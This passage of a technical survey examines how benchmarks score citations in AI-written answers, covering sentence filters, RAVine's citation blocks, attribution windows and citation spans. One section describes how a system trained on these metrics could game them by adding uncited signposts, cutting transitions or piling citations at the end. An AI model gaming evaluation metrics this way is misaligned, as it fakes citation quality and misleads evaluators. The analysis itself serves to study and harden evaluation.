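People and models also differ on which sentences should have a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked both to choose the sentence that should have one in each of 2,596 pairs from Wikipedia. The best model matched the human choice 62.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All eleven models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did. The shortfall was 22.6% for Mistral Small, but under 2% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

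This doesn't measure filtering accuracy, because both sentences in a pair may need a citation. Only one person judged each pair, so it is also unclear how often two people would have agreed. Still, it is a reason to check whether a filter drops dates and figures, which are often the claims readers most want to verify.

### What filter errors do to the score

A filter can drop a real claim, which hides a missing citation and usually raises the score. For example, the second sentence of the used-car report says that prices had generally fallen or stayed flat for the past two years. This claim is checkable, and no later sentence repeats it with a source, but a filter that exempts all introductions would remove it because it is in the introduction.

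A filter can also create a false failure by keeping a sentence that makes no claim. The system then loses a mark even though nothing is wrong with the sentence. *LongCite* gives "The proposed method has the following advantages:" as an example of a sentence that needs no citation.

A filter's two errors, dropping claims and keeping non-claims, can cancel in the score. Suppose an answer has 60 claim sentences with good citations, 20 claim sentences without any, and 20 sentences that make no claim. Its true recall is 60 of 80, or 75%. A filter that looks only at the uncited sentences and gets 15% of each kind wrong will drop three claims and keep three non-claims. The score is still 60 of 80, but the list of failures now omits three claims that lack citations and includes three sentences that don't need them. This will mislead a developer who uses the list to fix the system.

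Cancellation depends on the mix of sentences. If the same answer had 60 sentences that make no claim, the filter would wrongly keep nine of them, and recall would fall to 60 of 86, or 70%. With an imperfect filter, connecting prose still lowers recall, though much less than it does in ALCE.

When the filter runs also matters. Wan and colleagues filter every sentence before looking at citations, so a mistake can remove a claim whose citation is wrong. Mayfield and colleagues, like *LongCite*, consider whether a sentence needs a citation only if it has none. This order seems safer because every citation the system provides still gets checked.

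The filter sets the denominator of recall, so a published recall is hard to interpret without the number of claims it was calculated from. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers, this number ranges from 345 for claude-haiku-4.5 to 658 for claude-opus-5.

### How a system could gain by writing more or less

Training a system to score well under one of these rules may change how it writes without improving its citations. An answer with ten claim sentences, five of them properly supported, scores 50%. Adding five uncited signposts, such as "Several factors matter here," lowers the score to 33% if they count as failures and raises it to 67% if they count as passes, as in *LongCite*. Under the second rule, the score approaches 100% with enough signposts, although the same five claims still lack support. This follows from the formula, and *LongCite* doesn't test whether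 any system raises its score this way.

When every uncited sentence fails, the easiest way to raise the score is to delete introductions and transitions, which may make a long report harder to follow. The other way is to attach a citation to every sentence. Wan and colleagues saw something like this when they had models write an answer first and add citations afterwards. On questions that required reasoning about lecture videos, this raised Gemini-2.5-Flash's coverage from 63.0% to 73.8% but lowered its score for whether the citations supported the facts from 63.4% to 44.9%. The models tended to attach abstract reasoning steps to more or less random moments in the video. When models cited as they wrote, only 3 of the 37 sentences that needed no citation had one.

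Leaving sentences that need no citation out of the score removes most of the incentive to add or cut signposts. It also creates a smaller incentive to put unsupported claims in opening sentences or closing summaries, where the filter is likely to exempt them. Evaluators can make this easier to spot by publishing the number of exempted sentences, the number of claim sentences and the number of claim sentences that passed. Readers can then calculate the score with the exempted sentences failed, left out or passed, and see whether a system's lead depends on that choice.

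## Cutting the text at its citations

Most rules for uncited sentences require a person or a model to decide which sentences should have had a source. Cutting the text at its citations avoids most of these decisions. At each citation, all the text since the previous one becomes one block and gets one verdict, whether it contains introductions, claims or transitions. Xu and colleagues use this unit in *RAVine*, their benchmark for search systems that write reports.

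### The splitting rule

Xu and colleagues object to scoring sentences because some sentences state general knowledge that needs no citation, and because a complete factual statement may take several sentences. They also object to scoring extracted claims, because a language model adds noise when it extracts them from a report.

Their rule cuts the text at each citation. Let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the positions in a report where citations appear, in order, and let $p_0$ be the start of the text. Block $i$ is the text from $p_{i-1}$ to $p_i$, and the evaluator scores it together with the citations at $p_i$. Adjacent citations share a position. Any text after $p_m$ has no closing citation. Ordinary code can do this, so the same report always gives the same blocks.

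The rule assumes that a citation covers everything since the previous one, and the benchmark's prompt tells models to write that way. Models may cite only at the end of a sentence, should try to finish a statement before citing, and may not list sources at the end of the report. Xu and colleagues say that most search agents, such as Deep Research, already cite after complete statements.

Someone auditing a finished product can't set these conditions. Liu and colleagues' sentence about fruit that grows on trees would become four blocks, one for each citation, and the first would contain only the word "Blueberries". Such sentences may be rare. Of the 600 sentences that Wan and colleagues annotated, 14.8% had more than one citation, and 3% had multiple citations spread through the sentence. The 3% figure excludes sentences with a single citation in the middle.

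Models don't always follow the prompt either. One of the two Qwen3-32B reports that Xu and colleagues print is about the Vietnam War's effect on the US economy in 1968. Its first section cites a web page for the cost of the war and the budget deficit, then adds a sentence saying that the war forced cuts in domestic programs. The splitting rule puts this sentence in the next block, which is about inflation and cites a different website.

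Other methods use a model to match text to its citation. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking references in scientific manuscripts, records sentences before and after a citation that the cited source also supports. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, has separate categories for claims whose citation is elsewhere in the same section or in an earlier one. Both can handle the sentence about domestic programs, but neither is as repeatable as a mechanical cut.

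### How *RAVine* scores a block

*RAVine* compares each block with a list of nuggets, the points a good answer should contain, and then checks whether the block cites the pages those nuggets came from. It doesn't check whether the cited page supports the block.

Gemini-2.5-flash, which also scores the reports, builds the list in advance from web passages that the TREC 2024 RAG track had marked as relevant to each query. It writes nuggets of about ten words from these passages and merges similar ones, and each merged nugget keeps all its source pages. It then labels a nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

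A block gets 1 point for a nugget it fully contains, 0.5 for one it partly contains and 0 otherwise. Writing $s_v$ and $s_o$ for the points on vital and okay nuggets, and $N_v$ and $N_o$ for the number of each on the list,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum s_v + 0.5 \sum s_o}{N_v + 0.5\,N_o}.$$

The source pages of the nuggets that a block matches are its expected pages. With $E$ for this set and $C$ for the pages the block cites,

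$$\text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C|}.$$

These measures have the same names as ALCE's but differ in meaning, because a citation earns credit here for being on a list.

Xu and colleagues average the block scores to score the report. This is straightforward for recall and precision. For completeness, however, if four blocks each covered a different quarter of the nuggets, the report would cover all of them but a literal average would give it only 25%. The published completeness figures are therefore presumably totals of the points across the whole report.

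The paper's appendix refines recall in two ways. Only pages that the model retrieved during its search can be expected pages, and each nugget can have at most three. Pages are also weighted, so a page that supports two of the matched nuggets counts twice as much as a page that supports one. If a block has more than three expected pages, citing the three with the highest weights is enough for full recall. The cap is meant to stop models from raising their scores by citing many pages.

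For the bridge answer, suppose the list has three vital nuggets: the opening in 1932 and the closure in 1987, both from source A, and the 40,000 vehicles a day, from source B. It also has one okay nugget about the cost of construction, which the answer omits. Completeness is $3/3.5$, or 86%. The first block matches two nuggets from A and cites A, and the second matches one from B and cites B, so recall and precision are both 100%. The answer also says that the bridge reopened two years later, which A doesn't support, but this doesn't lower any of the scores.

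If the closure nugget also came from a page C, which the system retrieved but didn't cite, A would have a weight of 2 and C a weight of 1. Recall for the first block would then be two thirds, even though a second source for the closure would add little for most readers.

### What the 2025 results showed

The benchmark has 84 queries, taken from Bing's search logs, and a fixed collection of almost 11 million web pages. Xu and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, each with two kinds of search index and two limits on context length.

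The highest completeness was 47.5%, for Qwen3-32B in its "thinking" mode. Citation scores were much lower, with a best recall of 16.8% and a best precision of 20.4%, both from Qwen2.5-32B with the same index and context length. That model finished only 73.8% of its reports in this setting, and unfinished ones appear to count as zero. If so, its recall on the reports it completed was about 23%.

These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They are also hard to interpret as a measure of citation quality. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of keeping track of sources over many searches, but the scoring method could be partly responsible.

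### A sound citation can score zero

A block can score zero even when the page it cites fully supports it, if that page isn't on the list. In the bridge example, suppose the opening and closure nuggets came only from page C, and the system retrieved both A and C but cited A. The first block would score zero on recall and precision, although A confirms both facts.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in MMDocRAG, a benchmark that scores models on which quotes they cite from long documents. In 28% of the questions they examined, a quote outside the official list supplied a required fact on its own. When they rescored 91 published systems to credit quotes that state the same fact, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.601, and 11% of pairwise rankings among the 65 most competitive systems reversed. A language model identified the equivalent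 quotes. Two people reviewed a sample, including 15 MMDocRAG questions where the model had found an equivalent quote, and confirmed its finding in 13 of them.

*RAVine* should suffer less from this because a nugget can have several source pages. But the list of source pages includes only those that the TREC track had marked as relevant, and the same fact can appear on many other web pages. The size of the problem is unknown.

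It also affects one of the paper's main findings, that some models draw heavily on internal knowledge (what they learned in training). Xu and colleagues count a matched nugget as internal knowledge if the model retrieved none of the nugget's listed pages. A fact that the model found on an unlisted page would therefore be counted as internal knowledge.

A block that matches no nugget causes another problem, because its set of expected pages is empty. The table shows what the formulas give in each case.

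| Block | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a nugget and cites one of its expected pages | above 0 | above 0 |
| Matches a nugget and cites only a sound page off the list | 0 | 0 |
| Matches no nugget and cites a sound page | undefined (0/0) | 0 |
| Matches a nugget and has no citation | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

The Vietnam report suggests that an undefined recall counts as zero. Xu and colleagues say the model retrieved no relevant pages for this report, which would leave it with no expected pages, and its recall is given as 0. If undefined recall does count as zero, a well-sourced paragraph on a point missing from the list lowers both averages.

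Zero may still be the right score for that report. The model didn't open any of the four pages it cites. The search tool had given it their titles and headings, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would have to infer the rest. But the scoring method didn't establish that zero is right, because nobody compared the report with the pages. The method also doesn't penalize false statements. The report puts unemployment at 4.2% in 1968 and its peak at 3.8% in 1969, which can't be right.

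The method takes little compute because the judge reads each report once and never reads the cited pages. It still has some of the noise of model-based extraction. The model extracts nuggets from web pages instead of claims from reports, and its mistakes end up in the nugget list. This is arguably an improvement, since every system is graded against the same list, but a missing or badly worded nugget affects all of them.

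### Judging support by block

The splitting rule causes none of these problems. Without using nuggets, an evaluator can cut a report into blocks, give each block to a judge with the pages cited at its end, and ask whether those pages support the block.

In the bridge answer, the first block (s1 to s3) fails, or gets half credit for partial support, because source A doesn't mention the reopening. The second block (s4 and s5) passes.

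| Method | Block 1 | Block 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, pass or fail | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Support, with half credit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| *RAVine* recall, block 1 expects A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *RAVine* recall, block 1 expects only C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under ALCE, the same answer scores 1 out of 6. It scores higher with blocks mainly because s2 and s4 now share the citations that follow them, and because the opening remark no longer counts as a failure. But a failed block is harder to diagnose. A developer who sees that the first block failed still has to find the unsupported half of s3.

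*RAVine* leaves open whether blocks give more accurate verdicts than sentences, because neither the paper nor its appendix compares the two on the same reports. A fair test would split the same reports into blocks and into sentences, use the same judge for both, and compare the verdicts with those of people who had read the sources.

### Text before and after the citations

Xu and colleagues don't say what happens to text after the last citation, but their other sample report gives some evidence. It compares Western and Eastern views of euthanasia and has four citations, each at its own position. A comparison table, a section on recent trends and a conclusion follow the last one. The report's precision is 0.25. A block with one citation has a precision of either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.25 could come from one success in four blocks, but not from five blocks. The evaluation therefore seems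 to have left the ending out of the average, unless it left out one of the cited blocks instead.

Dropping the ending does no harm in the bridge answer, where the ending is only "That is the outline". In the euthanasia report, dropping the ending removes checkable claims from the citation score, including a figure of 65% for public support in New Zealand that appears nowhere else in the report.

Counting the ending as one failed block isn't much better. It would lower the bridge answer from 1 of 2 to 1 of 3 for a harmless remark, and a long ending full of unsupported claims would get the same penalty. It makes more sense to split the ending into sentences and check which of them need a citation. This brings back the filter that blocks were meant to avoid, but only for part of the text. An evaluator who doesn't want a filter can at least publish the share of each report that comes after the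 last citation.

Uncited text in the middle of a report has the opposite problem, because it is always grouped with the next citation. The third block of the euthanasia report begins with the law in Germany and the UK. It then covers Western ideas of autonomy, secularism, the Catholic Church and fears of abuse, crosses into a new section on the East, and ends with a Japanese court case. The citation at the end, to Wikipedia's article on the legality of euthanasia, was probably meant only for the sentences on Japan.

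A judge checking support would probably mark this block as partly supported or unsupported. Either verdict would suggest a problem with the Wikipedia citation, when the actual problem is that several paragraphs have no citation. One simple remedy is to end blocks at headings or paragraph breaks as well as at citations, and to treat any block without a citation like an uncited ending.

### Moving every citation to the end

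A report that puts all its citations at the end becomes a single block, which can hide citation mistakes under *RAVine*'s scoring. Suppose each of a report's three paragraphs is based on a different page on the list, but the model has mixed up the citations so that every paragraph cites the wrong page. Recall and precision are both zero. Moving the same three citations to the end raises both to 100%, although a reader then has even less idea which page to check for which claim.

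The benchmark's prompt forbids a list of sources at the end, but the stated reason is to save tokens, and the formulas don't penalize such a list.

With a judge of support, the effect depends on how the judge treats partial support. Suppose that each statement in a report has a chance $p$ of being supported, independently of the others, and that each block contains $k$ statements. A block passes in full with probability $p^k$. If every mixture of supported and unsupported statements earns half credit, the expected score is

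$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + p^k - (1-p)^k\right).$$

The table compares a good report ($p$ = 80%) with a poor one ($p$ = 30%).

| Statements per block | Good, pass or fail | Poor, pass or fail | Good, half credit | Poor, half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 51% | 3% | 75% | 34% |
| 10 | 11% | under 0.1% | 55% | 49% |

Under pass-or-fail grading, longer blocks lower both scores, so a system has a reason to cite often. With half credit, longer blocks move both scores toward 50% and almost eliminate the gap between the reports, so a poor system could gain by citing less often. These figures are illustrative, but the same pattern should hold for any judge that gives half credit easily.

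The definition of partial support can limit this. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, where the system marks the text that each citation covers, the judge gives half credit only if more than half of that text has support. Applied to blocks of ten statements, this rule would deny half credit to nearly all the blocks in the poor report. But the judge's prompt also defines full support as support for "most information in the statement", so a long block could get full marks even if it contained a false claim.

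*DEEPRUBRIC* also directly rewards systems for spreading their citations through the text. This part of the reward depends on how much of the answer the citations span, how evenly they are spaced, and how close their average position is to the middle. It makes up at most 4% of the citation reward and 0.8% of the total training reward. Even spacing is an imperfect goal, since a report may have good reason to put most of its evidence in one section. It may be more useful for an evaluator to publish the average and maximum block length, which would show both a pile of citations at the end and a long uncited stretch in the middle.

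### Passing a citation back to earlier sentences

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule as *RAVine* to assign citations but keeps the sentence as the unit. It evaluates research reports written in Markdown, a simple format for headings, lists and links. Its parser recognizes ordinary links, bare web addresses, footnotes and numbered references without using a language model, and it expands a range such as [1-3] into three citations.

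The parser then splits the text into sentences. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser also assigns it to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. The paper doesn't define "passage", but if a passage is a paragraph, a citation can't cover text from several sections, as one did in the euthanasia report.

The description isn't entirely clear about whether the judge then sees these sentences one at a time or together. Onweller and colleagues say they process each attribution "independently at the sentence level", so each sentence is probably paired with the link separately. The bridge answer would then give five pairs: s1, s2 and s3 with source A, and s4 and s5 with source B. The closing remark has no link and isn't scored.

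| Method | Judged with A | Judged with B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | s3 | s5 | 1 of 6 |
| Blocks | s1 to s3 together | s4 and s5 together | 1 of 2 |
| Backward assignment | s1, s2 and s3 separately | s4 and s5 separately | 3 or 4 of 5 |

The last result depends on how the judge scores s1, "Here is a short history", which has no facts to check. The judge passes text whose facts are "supported or consistent" with the page and fails text whose facts are absent from it. With s1 filtered out, the score is 3 of 4. Like blocks, backward assignment gives s2 and s4 the sources they need, but an error in s3 no longer affects s2. However, a judge who sees only s4, "Traffic then rose", has to guess what "then" refers to.

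The judge also compares each sentence with one link at a time. A sentence that needs two sources, such as the earlier example about cycling, fails against each one, even though together they support all of it. And because the judge checks only text with a link, the method doesn't measure how much of a report lacks citations.

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked. The share of pairs that passed the factual check was much lower, ranging from 24.4% for OSS-120B to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5.

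They also varied how much searching two models could do. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of pairs that passed fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to combine facts accurately when they have too many sources.

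That may be correct, but the parser could be causing part of the decline. If a model that searches more also writes more sentences between citations, the parser will assign each link to more sentences it was never meant to support. If the model combines more sources in each sentence, more pairs will fail because no single page supports the whole sentence. Either way, the pages would still be on topic, as they were here. Publishing the number of sentences per link and links per sentence at each search limit would help show how much of the decline comes from the models.

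## How much text one citation covers

Under the sentence rule, a citation covers the sentence it appears in, and under the block rule, it covers everything since the previous citation. Both rules approximate the citation span, which is the text the cited source supports. An evaluator can find the span by comparing the source with the text around the marker, but this is slow. In the bridge answer, source A supports s2 and half of s3, so its span is one and a half sentences. The sentence rule selects only s3 and misses s2, while the block rule selects s1 to s3 and wrongly includes s1.

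### Spans measured by hand

Which error is more common depends on how long spans usually are. Fetahu, Markert and Anand (2017), in *Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia*, measured span length for 509 citation-paragraph pairs from 134 Wikipedia articles. They split each paragraph into fragments at commas, colons and similar punctuation. One of them read every cited web page or news story and marked the fragments it supported, explicitly or implicitly. A second person relabelled a tenth of the cases, and the two agreed closely (Cohen's κ was 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

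They expressed the length of a span in sentences, so a sentence with three fragments, two of them covered, adds two thirds:

$$\text{span} = \sum_{\text{sentences}} \frac{\text{covered fragments in the sentence}}{\text{all fragments in the sentence}}$$

About 9% of the citations covered half a sentence or less, 63% covered more than half a sentence but no more than one, and 28% covered more than one. One sentence about Barack Obama's birth has three citations, one for the date, one for the hospital and one for his being the first president born in Hawaii. By contrast, one long news story supports seven sentences about the 2008 US Open tennis tournament.

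### Testing the two rules against the spans

Fetahu and colleagues then tested how well simple rules recover these spans. Their "citing sentence" rule is the same as the sentence rule. Their "inter-citation text" rule takes every sentence from the previous citation, or from the start of the paragraph, up to the marker. This is nearly *RAVine*'s block rule, except that it works in whole sentences and never crosses a paragraph break.

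In the table, precision is the share of the chosen text that the source covers, and recall is the share of the covered text that the rule chose. F1 combines the two into one number. These scores measure how well a rule finds the span, unlike citation precision and recall.

| Length of span | Share of citations | Citing sentence: precision / recall / F1 | Inter-citation text: precision / recall / F1 |
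|---|---|---|---|
| Half a sentence or less | 9% | 0.40 / 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 1.00 / 0.45 |
| Over half, up to one | 63% | 0.94 / 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.99 / 0.83 |
| Over one, up to two | 16% | 0.90 / 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 0.84 / 0.74 |
| Over two | 12% | 0.80 / 0.32 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.81 / 0.73 |
| All | 100% | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.94 / 0.77 |

Overall, the sentence rule does slightly better. The inter-citation rule finds more of the covered text but adds far more that the source doesn't cover. The extra words average 113% of the true span's length, compared with 35% for the sentence rule. A few very bad cases probably account for much of the 113%, because when a citation supports only half a sentence at the end of a long uncited stretch, the inter-citation rule adds several times the length of the true span.

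The inter-citation rule does better on spans longer than one sentence, and for spans over two sentences the gap is large (0.73 against 0.42). The better rule therefore depends on the mix of span lengths in the text. By a rough calculation from the table, the inter-citation rule would have the higher average F1 if more than about 43% of citations covered more than one sentence, assuming its accuracy on short and long spans did not change.

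If a scoring method assigns too little text to a citation, it treats supported sentences as unsourced, and if it assigns too much, it can fail a sound citation.

Fetahu and colleagues also trained a model to label the fragments, using features such as their distance from the marker and the words they share with the source. It did much better than either rule on spans of half a sentence or less, with an F1 of 0.68, but its overall F1 of 0.75 was below that of both rules. The figures for each length also come from models trained separately on spans of that length, so an evaluator who doesn't yet know a span's length can't choose the right model. The technique is old, and a current language model that read the source would probably do better.

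### Skipped sentences and text after the marker

Neither rule can match a span with a gap in it, such as when a source supports the first and third sentences of a passage but not the second. The published percentages imply that about one in six spans longer than one sentence skipped at least one sentence in this way. Any rule that credits a citation with an unbroken run of text must either include the unsupported sentence or leave out the supported one before it.

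In 3.7% of cases the span included text after the marker. An invented example is "A 1990 survey recorded every closure of the bridge.[A] It lists the repairs of 1987." The second sentence also draws on the survey, but the block rule would assign it to the next source. Such spans may be more common in scientific writing, where, as Fetahu and colleagues note, a citation often names the authors at the beginning of a sentence. One earlier method for scientific papers starts from the citing sentence and searches only the sentences after it for more covered text.

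The text a citation covers can also start before the previous citation. The inter-citation rule, which takes everything between two citations, missed 19% of the covered text in spans over two sentences. Most of the missed text probably comes before the earlier citation, since citations rarely cover text that follows them. Missing it is often harmless for scoring because that text has its own citation, but it matters if that citation is a bad one.

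### From Wikipedia to model output

These figures show that no fixed rule recovers every span, even in text by people who usually cite with some care. They are weaker evidence of how often each kind of span occurs elsewhere. Fetahu and colleagues grouped articles by number of citations before sampling, so the shares may not hold even for Wikipedia as a whole. They also included only web and news sources, and their paragraphs had about one citation for every two sentences.

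Citation habits vary even among human writers. For *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) collected sentences from the best articles in 18 language editions of Wikipedia. They counted a sentence as cited if it contained a citation or its paragraph ended with one. By that rule, about 98% of the English sentences were cited, compared with 69% of the German and 62% of the Dutch.

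That rule is broader than the block rule, since a citation at the end of a paragraph counts for every sentence in it, even those before an earlier citation. It was adequate for its original purpose of training models to recognize sentences that need a source. It would be far too broad for checking support, because the average citation in the 2017 study covered less than a third of its paragraph.

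A larger difference between the Wikipedia figures and model output is that the figures include no citations with a span of zero, because Fetahu and colleagues left out citations that didn't suit their paragraph at all. Many model citations support nothing in the text around them, so their span is zero.

The definition of a span also creates a problem for checking citations. Source A doesn't mention the reopening of the bridge, so the reopening is outside A's span, although the writer evidently meant the citation to cover it. An evaluator who judged only the text inside each span would pass every citation. To find errors, the evaluator needs to know what the citation was meant to cover and check whether the source supports it. Some of the "extra" text that the two rules picked up in Wikipedia may therefore have faulty citations that an evaluator would want to catch.

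There is less evidence on how much text a citation covers in model output. Wan and colleagues looked at 71 model-written sentences with several citations grouped at the end. In every case, their annotators judged that each citation applied to every fact in the sentence. For such sentences, it seems safe to assume the citations cover at least the whole sentence. However, the sentences came from answers about videos and other media, and the finding doesn't show whether the citations also covered earlier sentences.

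Where a model places citations also depends on its instructions. *RAVine* prompts the model to cite after a complete statement, which may take several sentences. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), which compares ways to make models cite, includes a prompt to put each marker immediately after the clause it supports. The same model could well produce long cited spans under the first prompt and short ones under the second, so a rule that suits one benchmark may not suit another.

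### The attribution window

An evaluator can treat the reach of a citation as a setting and report the score at several values, instead of choosing between the sentence rule and the block rule. *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of clinical answers mentioned earlier, does this with an attribution window. A citation covers the $k$ claim sentences immediately before it, but never reaches past the previous citation. Coverage is the share of claim sentences that have at least one citation under this rule.

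The study tested 14 models on 222 questions that a language model had written from four medical guidelines. Each model received the same guideline sections and a prompt to answer in two or three short sentences, with a marker after each clinical claim. Every marker had to include a short word-for-word quote from the guideline.

To find the claim sentences, the researchers first removed the markers and recorded their positions, because punctuation inside the quotes would have caused errors in sentence splitting. They then split the text with standard software and dropped anything shorter than 15 characters. Finally, they used the model deepseek-v4-flash to remove incomplete sentences and those that made no clinical claim.

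The share of sentences this filter keeps depends on how a model writes its citations. It kept 98% of claude-opus-5's sentences but only 44% of claude-haiku-4.5's. The smaller model often used quoted evidence as part of its own sentence, so removing the markers left little of the claim. Its coverage figures therefore describe less than half of its sentences.

The bridge answer has four claim sentences, s2 to s5.

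| Window | Credited to A | Credited to B | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | s3 | s5 | 2 of 4 |
| $k=2$ or more | s2, s3 | s4, s5 | 4 of 4 |

With $k=1$, the window works much like the sentence rule. The main difference is that it skips sentences without a claim, so a marker after a closing remark still counts for the last claim before it. With a large $k$, the window covers all the claim sentences in a block, though each can still get its own verdict.

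### How coverage changes with the window

The study reports coverage for windows up to $k=5$. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 71.9% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| glm-4.7-flash | 66.1% | 78.4% | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| glm-5.2 | 92.1% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
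| gpt-5-mini | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

For 11 of the 14 models, widening the window from one claim sentence to five adds at most 2.5 points of coverage. These models mostly cited after every claim, as instructed, so the sentence rule and the block rule give almost the same coverage. The choice of rule matters much more for gpt-4.1-mini, which tended to put its citations at the end of the answer.

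The increases also show how often claim sentences share a citation. Each claim sentence that becomes covered at $k=2$ is the second one back from a marker. For gpt-4.1-mini, these sentences make up 22.3% of all claim sentences, while those nearest a marker make up 49.6%. So about 45% of its citation positions (22.3 divided by 49.6) have at least two claim sentences to cover. For claude-opus-5, the figure is about 0.3%.

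When coverage stops rising, the claims still uncovered have no citation after them, so no backward window can cover them. Coverage for claude-haiku-4.5 doesn't change after $k=2$, so the remaining 21% of its claims must come after the last citation in an answer or be in answers without any citations. The researchers also noticed that this model tends to add a recap without a source.

The choice of window can also change the ranking. Of the three weakest models, gpt-4.1-mini comes last at $k=1$ and first at $k=5$, and claude-haiku-4.5 does the reverse. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. In two repeat runs, gpt-4.1-mini's coverage at $k=1$ was 44.4% and 51.2%, and in one run claude-haiku-4.5 and glm-4.7-flash were almost tied. But gpt-4.1-mini was last at $k=1$ in all three runs, by at least 16 points.

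A narrow window is fair here because the prompt specified where every model should put its citation markers. In an audit of a product whose instructions are unknown, the same window would penalize a system that cites once per paragraph, even if all its sources were sound. The window would probably also matter more in a report of several pages than in these very short clinical answers, because a citation in a longer text could more easily cover several sentences.

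### Coverage is not support

A claim sentence counts as covered if a citation is close enough, whatever the source contains. Suppose we removed [A] from the bridge answer, leaving only [B]. Coverage would rise from 25% to 100% as $k$ goes from 1 to 4, although B was cited only for the two traffic sentences and may support neither of the others.

*Verifiable by Construction* judged support only at $k=1$. A model classified each claim as fully, partly or not supported by its quotes. Two of the researchers checked 70 of these verdicts and agreed with about nine in ten. For claude-opus-5, 98.0% of claims had a citation, but only 37.1% had full support from quotes that matched the guideline, partly because the quotes were so short. For gpt-4.1-mini, 13.2% of claims had such support.

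The published figures put bounds on how much a wider window could change these shares. Because no window reaches past the previous marker, the claims already covered at $k=1$ keep the same quotes at $k=5$, and their verdicts shouldn't change. The wider window would give matching quotes to another 26.9% of gpt-4.1-mini's claims. The model's share would stay at 13.2% if none of those claims had full support and rise to about 40% if all of them did. If 36% of them did, the same rate as for claims with matching quotes at $k=1$, the share would be about 23%. The share for claude-opus-5 could rise by at most 0.3 points.

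The rise in gpt-4.1-mini's coverage from 49.6% to 86.3% therefore mostly reflects where the model places its citation markers. Checking whether those distant citations support the text would require judging support again with the wider window.

### A window that tests support

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) requires systems to write the related-work section of a research paper, and uses a window of sentences to test whether citations support the text. A sentence passes if the sources cited in it, or within $w$ sentences before or after it, together support all of it. The main results use $w=1$.

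In the bridge answer, only s5 passes at $w=0$. At $w=1$, s2 can use source A from the next sentence and s4 can use source B, so three sentences pass. The window also extends backward, so a sentence that continues from the citation before it can use that source. This suits literature reviews, which often name a paper once and then describe it over several sentences.

When Patel and colleagues raised the window width $w$ from 0 to 5, the scores of all the systems they compared went up. A wider window gives the judge more sources and takes none away, so this increase is nearly guaranteed and can't show which width is right. Patel and colleagues warn that a very wide window credits citations far from the claim, which readers would struggle to connect to it.

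Even a narrow window can hide a misplaced citation. If the citations of two neighboring sentences are swapped, both sentences still pass at $w=1$. The benchmark's precision measure should catch this error, because it checks whether each source supports at least one claim in the sentence that cites it. An evaluator who uses a window for recall therefore has a good reason to measure precision sentence by sentence.

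### Leaving the span to the judge

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for AI systems that help with scientific research, sets no limit on how much text one citation covers. One of its tests scores long cited answers to 100 computer science questions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists one claim per sentence, with the citations that do and don't support it. The prompt tells the judge to "assume that consecutive sentences can share citations", as they typically do in academic writing, and to skip high-level introductions.

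With this instruction, a judge could credit source A to s2 and s3 of the bridge answer, and source B to s4 and s5. It could also handle a skipped sentence or one that follows its citation, because it can use the text's meaning as well as the marker's position.

The drawback is that the same model decides both which citations belong to a sentence and whether they support it. The prompt doesn't limit how many sentences can share a citation, so a lenient judge could match a sentence to any source that supports it. Two judges might also assign citations to sentences differently, which can't happen with a fixed window.

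Bragg and colleagues compared their overall scores with experts' rankings of the answers and found moderate agreement on how the systems ranked (Kendall's τ = 0.467). The correlation rose to 0.800 when they excluded one system whose answers the experts consistently disliked. But the experts ranked whole answers, partly on organization and flow, so the agreement doesn't show whether the judge assigned citations correctly.

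Hirsch and colleagues use a model to decide which citations belong to a sentence, then test separately whether those citations support it. The model assigns citations by meaning because research systems often don't cite every sentence. Separating the steps lets a developer see whether a failure came from the assignment or from the source, but it takes more model calls. Hirsch and colleagues compared the final verdicts with human labels, which doesn't show how accurate the assignment is by itself.

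### Having the writer mark the span

*CoWriter* (2026), a system for writing documents together with a language model, has the model mark which words each citation covers, much as *DEEPRUBRIC* does. Under its instructions, the model must link the words a source supports to the relevant lines of that source and must not put a bare reference at the end of a sentence. If several sources support the same words, they all go in one link.

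In one of its examples, the link covers the words "Both trials reported a comparable reduction in relapse". The rest of the sentence, outside the link, says that the reduction remained significant after adjustment. Under a rule that a citation covers its whole sentence, an evaluator would credit the sources with both statements. With the link, the evaluator can see that the system has given no source for the second, which is a separate and important claim.

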